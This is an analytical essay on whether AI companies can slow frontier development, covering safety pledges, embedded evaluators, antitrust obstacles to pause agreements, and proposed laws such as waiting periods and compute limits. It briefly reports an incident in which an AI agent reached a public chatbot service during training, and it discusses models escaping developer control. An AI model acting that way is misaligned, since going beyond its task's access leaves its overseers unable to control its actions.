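None of these records could show whether the probability of catastrophe is 75%, 25% or 1%. But researchers could test whether extra time makes later models safer, an assumption the case for slowing down depends on. They could give one team six more months to work on a model's safety, then see whether its methods also made the next, more capable model easier to control.

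## Can AI companies slow down by promise or agreement?

AI companies have made many promises about safety, but outsiders can check few of them, and a company can usually change a promise once it becomes expensive to keep. A binding agreement between rivals could achieve more, but in the United States it might be illegal.

### Promises about the prize

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. If rivals believed this promise, a leading developer could take its time without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI. The promise could even encourage racing, because a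 developer that got far enough ahead would gain OpenAI's help.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which a company promises to give away a large share of its profits if they become extraordinarily high. Suppose developers A and B from the earlier example had each promised to give away two-thirds of anything they earned above 50. A developer that raced alone would keep 60 of its 80. After allowing for the one-in-five chance of catastrophe, it would expect 48, less than the 50 it gets when both slow down. Giving away half would not be enough, since the lone racer would still expect 52. But if B raced, A would expect 40 by racing and only 16 by slowing down. The promise therefore removes the incentive to race when the other developer slows down, but A still has to trust B to slow down.

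A windfall clause would be easier to check than most promises, because outsiders could use company accounts. But it applies only after a company has won the race, and that company could spend the money on growth before it counted as profit.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, it tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and promises not to release a model until its safeguards are strong enough for the risks it poses. Other leading developers then published similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

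In the first version, Anthropic also promised to define the fourth level of risk by the time it reached the third. It had dropped that promise by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. That policy did not contain the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised. Readers could discover the change only by opening a marked-up document linked from the policy's web page.

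The more important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt a dangerous model in cases where a competitor had already released a similar one. Those are the cases where halting would lose it the most business.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends policies that companies keep revising. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, so he suggests that companies treat early commitments like the first version of a product, to try out and improve. In his view, critics should judge commitments less by their rigour and more by how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. This is sensible for safety tests, which nobody yet knows how to do well. The argument is weaker for pledges to pause, because a company makes such a pledge to show others what it will do when pausing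 hurts. Rivals can't rely on the pledge if the company may revise it at that moment.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others. The developers would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

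The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's conditional promise to slow down as one it will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. That may be true, but the promise is still worth making. If two developers would both slow down if they trusted each other, neither loses anything by saying so, and the remaining problem is how to check that both have done it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, made an unconditional appeal to every developer to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Felstead notes that no developer paused.

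The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked the US government for help but could not commit their employers to anything. The heads of the companies spoke up two months later. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, that companies and governments in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that the United States then seek cooperation with China.

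*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI replied "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 pm that the industry needed to pace the frontier. At 7 pm, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would regard the whole thing as a bid to capture the regulators.

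Nobody named a speed, a date or a limit in these replies. The only specific new pledge came from Altman, who said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators "with employee-like access", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help a company notice danger, but none of them limits how fast it develops AI. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no penalty.

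### How far embedded evaluators' access goes

Amodei had in mind organisations such as METR, whose staff would have continuing access to a developer's systems, training and safety practices. They would check that the developer follows its own procedures, report incidents as they happen and assess its models independently. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. A developer can admit evaluators without consulting its competitors, so this part of his plan is legally the easiest to carry out.

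Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The blogger thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but says neither gives them the full access an employee has. The companies want to protect their intellectual property, so giving full access proved expensive and inconvenient.

An evaluator who can read safety reports but not training plans might be able to confirm that a model passed its tests, but not whether the company had delayed its next training run. The comparison with banking is also limited because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while a developer that voluntarily invited an evaluator can end the arrangement.

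Evaluators can reassure a company's rivals only if they are allowed to share their findings with someone outside the company. A public statement that the company had kept to its announced pause would help and would reveal few trade secrets.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote this in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They added that OpenAI had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

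The pause followed a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI had lost control of its agents before it stopped, and might have had to stop even if it had not been concerned about pacing. The cost OpenAI mentions is plausible, but no outsider has measured it.

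Anthropic announced on the same day that it was delaying the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to protect the model better against theft and to improve its behaviour. It said no incident had caused the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

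Smaller research projects continue. Amodei accepts that they will make up for some but not all of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research may continue, and the company's researchers get time to study the new model. If a developer finished such a model every four months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 12%, and by less if staff spent the two weeks on capability research with older models. The wait does little to slow development, and is more useful as a trial of a rule that lawmakers could later lengthen and apply to all developers.

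People outside Anthropic would struggle to verify that these things had happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14 days.

The one partial check on Anthropic's claim is a document it filed with regulators on 26 October, before selling shares to the public in November. In it, Anthropic told investors it had chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month. A company takes a legal risk if it makes false statements in such a filing, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. The filing also means that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay before announcing it on 30 November.

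The same critic notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models followed on 9 November. The delay could still be real, because a later start to pre-training affects models that customers would see months afterwards. But the releases mean that Anthropic had given up little revenue by the time it took credit for slowing down. It probably gave up more earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had likely used up much of a lead of several months.

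### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

In their statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a system with the right goals might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits would loosen as safety techniques improved. A developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. It says such monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

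Any such scheme needs a measure of capability that works for every developer. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives a passage the probability P, and the passage consists of n pieces, its perplexity is

P^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next pieces. A lower perplexity is better.

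This number is hard to compare between companies, partly because models divide text into pieces in different ways. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000. If one divides the sentence into two pieces and the other into four, their perplexities are 100 and 10, although they predict the sentence equally well. Developers could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per letter, but they would also have to agree on the text and make sure no model had seen it in training.

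A harder problem is that a model can become more capable without predicting text any better. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer just below a threshold could therefore make its model more capable by giving it more time to reason, or better tools, without changing its perplexity.

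OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time, despite the figures' commercial sensitivity, to help establish a shared measure. But it calculated the figures from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Perplexity may be a reasonable way to follow one company's training, but it is too easy to get around to serve as the main test in an agreement between companies that have reason to cheat.

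### The race to the top

Most of these measures are ones that Anthropic took first or says others should copy. Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", meaning that a successful company can make caution advantageous, so that its rivals adopt it out of self-interest. He does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

His best example is recruitment. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. Other companies can use published safety techniques for free, and the public can compare detailed risk reports. Anthropic also argues that if it alone stopped, the main result would be that another company, perhaps a less careful one, took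 the lead.

In the earlier example, if B races, A expects 40 by racing and 16 by slowing down. A reputation for caution would have to bring A staff and customers worth more than 24 to make slowing down its best choice whatever B does. A developer gives up far less by publishing a safety report, so a much smaller reward would be enough to spread that practice.

The record fits this pattern. Other developers copied the scaling policy, and OpenAI promised to match the embedded evaluators within three hours. Neither step required a company to give up its position. But when keeping a pledge might have lost Anthropic the lead, its competitors did not match the pledge and Anthropic weakened it.

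The main objection is that a company has to build highly capable models to have this influence, and doing so pushes its rivals to hurry. Amodei admits this, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Each advance shows competitors what is possible, and their investors and customers then expect them to match it. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three developers makes the other two slow down too, so a leader that keeps racing for influence gives up that benefit.

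thezvi takes the objection further. If the best practices in the industry are still inadequate, then encouraging everyone to adopt them while everyone also speeds up is a poor bargain. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which leaves less reason to insist on leading.

It is hard to say how much less, because nobody has measured either effect. A company slightly behind the leader could still publish research and recruit on its reputation. But if it fell far enough behind, the best researchers might lose interest, and governments might stop asking its opinion. Anthropic's record is mixed, and both its admirers and its critics can find examples in it. The argument is most convincing for safety techniques that others can copy, and least convincing as a reason to release a more powerful model first.

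### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If separate promises are too weak, developers could instead agree on a common pace. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are normally among them. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

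Sharing safety information is different from agreeing to delay releases because each company remains free to decide what to do with the information. If company A tells company B about a jailbreak, B can repair its model and still release it on the day it had planned. But if they agree that neither will release anything before June, customers go without a model that one of the companies might have offered in March.

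Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that combines both. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once everyone meets agreed safety conditions. Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. The table also lists other forms of cooperation for comparison.

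| What the companies do | Likely position under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each decides separately to slow down | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| They share jailbreaks, attacks and defences | Little risk if they leave out prices, release dates and other business plans |
| They test models or do safety research together | Usually the rule of reason |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who can order pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test stops another's work |
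| They sign an agreement to pause | High risk, possibly illegal per se |
| They all obey a law that requires a pause | Little risk |

A pause works best if the companies commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats. But each of these steps would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who are not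 customers, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive, since successful plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Suppose a court found that an agreed slowdown had reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $2 a month for a year. The loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials have decided.

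The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight consider that protection only partial. They advise that a court would view a promise to invest together in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down collectively. The advice is legally sound, but an agreement that followed it would leave out the collective slowdown, which is the part that would stop the race.

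### The class action of September 2026

The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

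The plaintiffs also say the coordination began months earlier, and cite the July letter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes the letter as signed by the companies, but the signatories were employees.

The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. But they object to letting rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This objection closely follows the reasoning of the engineers' case.

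Proving an agreement may be harder. Several executives said in public that slowing down was right, but none said how much their company would slow down or on what condition. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which may be difficult because Anthropic released a new model four days after they sued. The companies' best defence is therefore that they promised each other almost nothing. For the same reason, their public statements give little assurance that they will slow down.

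The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move the claims against it to private arbitration, outside the courts. The plaintiffs opposed this in October, according to Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. This procedural ruling did not settle whether the companies had broken the law.

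### What antitrust officials have offered

Amodei had foreseen the problem in his September essay, which asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

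The phrase came from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who suspects that established companies want regulation and an exemption to keep newcomers out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq reports both statements, along with the views of two officials from the previous administration. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, said existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Antitrust Division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

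Congress seems unlikely to grant an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies, according to Huamani.

Woodward mentioned a 2014 joint statement by the FTC and the Justice Department as a possible template. In it, the agencies said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion and ways to block it, without breaking antitrust law. A similar statement for AI could cover jailbreaks, criminal misuse, incident reports and defences. It would do little to help companies coordinate a slowdown, because the agencies gave no such assurance about sharing information on output or business strategy, and discussions of release dates or training budgets involve both.

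Companies can describe a specific plan to cooperate and request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A letter might suit a joint testing centre, whose rules the companies can describe precisely in advance. According to Mondaq, courts may find official guidance persuasive, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, so a letter would not have prevented September's class action.

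The two agencies are also revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They could use the revision to say which kinds of AI safety work they would accept and whether they would ever judge a pause under the rule of reason.

### Exemption, safe harbour or guidance?

Exemptions, safe harbours and guidance are different things, though people in this debate often use the words interchangeably. An exemption puts conduct beyond the reach of the antitrust laws, and only Congress can create one. A safe harbour is an official assurance that a defined kind of cooperation will not lead to prosecution. It protects companies from private lawsuits only if Congress writes that protection into law. Guidance explains how the agencies read existing law, and they can withdraw it.

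The case for more protection is that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation for fear of years of litigation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, an earlier paper by Felstead, warns that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter joint testing and information sharing that would clearly do good. The lawsuit makes this fear more reasonable, since companies whose executives did little more than publicly agree with an essay now have to defend themselves in court. But nobody has counted the safety projects that companies abandoned for this reason, and a company that dislikes sharing could use antitrust law as an excuse. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

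The argument against an exemption is that it could protect the largest companies from competition. If every developer is held to the same pace, a smaller one can't catch up with the leaders. Companies that write the safety standards could also choose tests that only they can afford. And a slowdown can be profitable for the companies, as an ordinary cartel is. In the earlier example, slowing down together raises each developer's expected earnings from 40 to 50. Unlike a cartel, the slowdown spares people outside the companies an expected loss of 200, but a judge can see the agreement and the profits much more easily than a catastrophe that did not happen.

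The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November 2026. Most opposed an antitrust exemption and many wanted guidance, though the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) does not name the experts or give exact numbers. One said that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another objected to letting antitrust agencies weigh safety against competition, because officials might then accept any fashionable social goal as an excuse for a cartel.

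A narrow safe harbour for information sharing and joint testing seems worth the risk. Congress or the agencies could open it to small developers, require the companies to publish what they agreed, exclude prices and release dates, and end it after a few years unless someone shows that it helped. Protecting an agreement on the pace of development would be much harder to justify, because the companies would decide how much competition the public gets and officials would have no independent way to tell whether a delay was necessary or just suited the companies. A US exemption also would not protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe and elsewhere.

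Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, though he doubts that Congress will pass one soon. A law requiring frontier developers to stop at specified levels of capability would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with each other.

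## How could legislation limit the pace of development?

A law can bind developers that would never join a voluntary slowdown. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argued for legislation on these grounds on 30 November 2026, saying that one company backing out of its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public. But most AI safety rules don't limit the speed of development, so a developer could obey them all and still race.

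### Safety duties and speed limits

A safety duty requires a developer to take steps such as testing a model or reporting accidents while building it, whereas a speed limit restricts how soon the developer can build or deploy the next model. Suppose a law requires developers A and B to test each model for three months before releasing it. Both can train their next model during those months, so their products come out later but their research continues at the same pace. A might even work faster to start its three months of testing before B.

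Safety duties can still make a race less dangerous, as the safety-spending requirement in Gan's model did.

A safety duty limits the pace of development if a developer has to fulfil it before going any further. For example, the podcast host Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could forbid companies to train more powerful models until they can stop foreign governments from stealing the ones they have.

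The main state laws on frontier AI impose only safety duties and do not limit how fast a company may develop AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

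Even as safety requirements, such laws may be easy to satisfy on paper. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy alongside it. He worries that any developer could write a compliant risk report without changing its practices.

### Amodei's five principles

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants to strengthen these state laws and offers his five principles to Congress and to state and foreign lawmakers. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

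| Principle | What the law would require | Would it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | No |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a licensed third party, for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control | Only if the government blocks a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts who check safety practices from inside the company | No |
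| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones | Yes |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or use of models above certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety | Yes |

The first two principles cover models that a company has not released, because someone could steal such a model or it could escape the company's control. The second would let the government stop a training run as well as a release, but only by following a defined procedure. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to "a license to train" and considers this the essay's most far-reaching idea.

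In September, Amodei suggested two ways to limit the pace of frontier AI development: limiting the computing power that companies spend on capability research, or blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. A developer that solved its safety problems in a month could then continue, while one that ignored them would have to stop. But the agency enforcing the thresholds would have to measure both capability and safety, and developers don't yet agree on how to measure either.

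### How the waiting period would work

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may be possible soon. He does not want to forbid developers from using AI to write code that filters training data or to make their chips work more efficiently, which Anthropic and others have done for years.

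Dario Amodei proposes that when a developer finishes a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", it may not use the model to make future frontier models more capable for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could then extend the wait "substantially", according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The restriction covers only this use, so a hospital could work with the new model on its first day. The developer's researchers could continue with older models.

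Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods in a nuclear reactor absorb some of the particles that keep the chain reaction going, so that it doesn't run out of control.

An example with invented figures shows how this could work for AI. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build a new model with its current model's help, and each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the next four models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days. With a 60-day wait, the developer has to use the older model for the first 60 days of work on the second new model, which gets half of the work done. The first new model then does the other half in 30 days, so the second new model takes 90 days instead of 60.

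| Length of the wait | Second new model is ready | Fourth new model is ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 180 | Day 225 |
| 14 days | Day 187 | Day 246 |
| 60 days | Day 210 | Day 300 |
| 90 days | Day 225 | Day 330 |

Without a wait, the gaps between models would keep halving, and every later model, no matter how many there were, would be ready before day 240. Any wait prevents this, which supports Amodei's comparison, but progress still accelerates. With a 60-day wait, the fourth model is ready 30 days after the third, while the third is still in its own waiting period. The rule allows this because it restricts what a new model may work on but not how many new models the company may train with older ones. An agency that saw this happening would have to lengthen the wait, so its power to do so may matter more than the wait's initial length.

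The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may extend its own 14-day wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay would stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately. It would, but in the example a 14-day wait delays the fourth model by only three weeks.

A developer could evade the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significant". It could use a model before its training officially ended. It could also describe capability research as safety research, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably serves both purposes. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's records could check which model worked on which project, so the fourth principle probably can't work without the third.

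The more AI itself contributes to AI development, the more a waiting period would slow real progress. METR found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But some researchers think Anthropic's progress is explained by its spending on computing power, which was growing even faster, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Its author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity. If those researchers are right, the waiting period would achieve less than the example suggests, and a limit on computing power would achieve more.

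### Bans, safety cases, computing limits and liability

The table compares the waiting period with the main alternatives. Its entries on loopholes and on the effects on smaller developers are judgements, because the proposals leave many details open.

| Measure | Trigger | Enforcer | Likely way round it | Effect on smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A developer finishes a much more capable frontier model | A qualified agency | Small steps, or capability research under another name | None until they approach the frontier |
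| Ban on superintelligence | A model surpasses human intellectual abilities | Probably prosecutors and courts | Denying that the model qualifies, or moving abroad | Little from the ban, possibly a lot from the pause that comes with it |
| Safety-case regime | A developer wants to deploy a model | Independent auditors | Persuasive but weak arguments | High costs if the regime covers them |
| Limit on training compute | A training run exceeds a set number of calculations | An agency that can inspect data centres | More efficient methods, or several smaller runs | None below the limit, so they could catch up |
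| Liability | A careless developer causes harm | Injured people and courts | Having too little money to pay | Insurance may cost more than they can afford |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

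The permanent ban would be hard to apply by itself. AI already outperforms people at some mental tasks but not others, and a developer might discover only after training a model that the ban covered it. The temporary pause avoids this problem because it takes effect before anyone gets close to building a banned model. It is also the strictest limit on the pace of development among these proposals. If Congress could not agree on comprehensive rules, the pause might last for years.

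A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In a safety-case regime, a developer would have to convince independent auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and halt development if it could not. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against this approach on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A developer's discoveries could also be dangerous before it deploys anything, because someone might steal them.

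Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If a government tried to make the standard precise by capping the risk, for instance at a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, auditors would still have to decide whose risk estimate to believe. Two experts could estimate the same model's risk at one in ten and one in a million. Amodei's capability thresholds have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide when safeguards are good enough.

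A limit on training compute needs much less judgement, because an inspector can estimate the number of calculations from the chips a company used and how long they ran. It would also be closest to the common rule in Gan's model. However, a fixed limit becomes looser as methods improve. If the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability halves each year, then after three years an unchanged limit will permit a model that would have needed eight times as many calculations at the start. Parekh adds that a limit would directly reduce demand for chips, so chip companies would have reason to oppose it.

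Liability works differently because it makes a careless developer pay after someone is harmed. Amodei wants to keep liability and argues that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. For ordinary harms, such as a faulty AI agent deleting a customer's records, the risk of paying damages gives the developer a good reason to test more carefully.

Liability does much less to prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a court could order the developer responsible to pay the 1,000 that the catastrophe costs everyone else, but the developer would have nothing left to pay with, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't change the decision to race. For liability to deter them, developers would have to put up money in advance. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that they set up a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures,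 to enforce safety standards and review incidents. Each developer would lose money if another was careless, so they would have a reason to watch each other. Their contributions would still be tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

### Who would control the regulator?

Many critics think Amodei is asking for rules that suit Anthropic. When the company called for a slowdown in June 2026, David Sacks replied that it warned of catastrophe and then raced ahead. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote, as quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. After the November essay, the conservative site Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claimed that the outside auditors would come from a network of organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

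According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, thinks that regulating companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

thezvi quotes Amodei's reply that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He has a point, since without rules the same companies would make the decisions with even less supervision. His rules would also exempt start-ups at first, but a start-up would begin to bear the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival to the leaders, when they would most like to hold it back. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by having the government choose and pay the evaluators, and by setting rules that restrict the leaders more than their rivals. A limit on training compute would do so, because smaller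 companies could keep growing until they reached it.

The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's own lobbying. In October it gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a threat to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

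This draft would hardly slow anyone down, because it applies only when a disaster is close. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson defending its contents as "sensible policies". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the November essay but says the draft is the only federal bill the company has supported, according to Common Dreams. He thinks Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". The fairest test will be whether Anthropic now campaigns for a bill that contains the limits on the pace of development its chief executive has asked for.

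Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off. A power to stop training runs could be abused. For example, an administration could use it against a company that had criticised the president, or spare one that had supported him.

The US government was already able to remove Claude Fable 5 with a single letter, so a law that required written reasons, set deadlines and allowed appeals would restrain officials more than they are restrained now. Involving a judge, as Anthropic's October draft does, would also help, although the judge would need technical advice and an urgent case might leave little time to hear it.

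### Too much slowing or too little?

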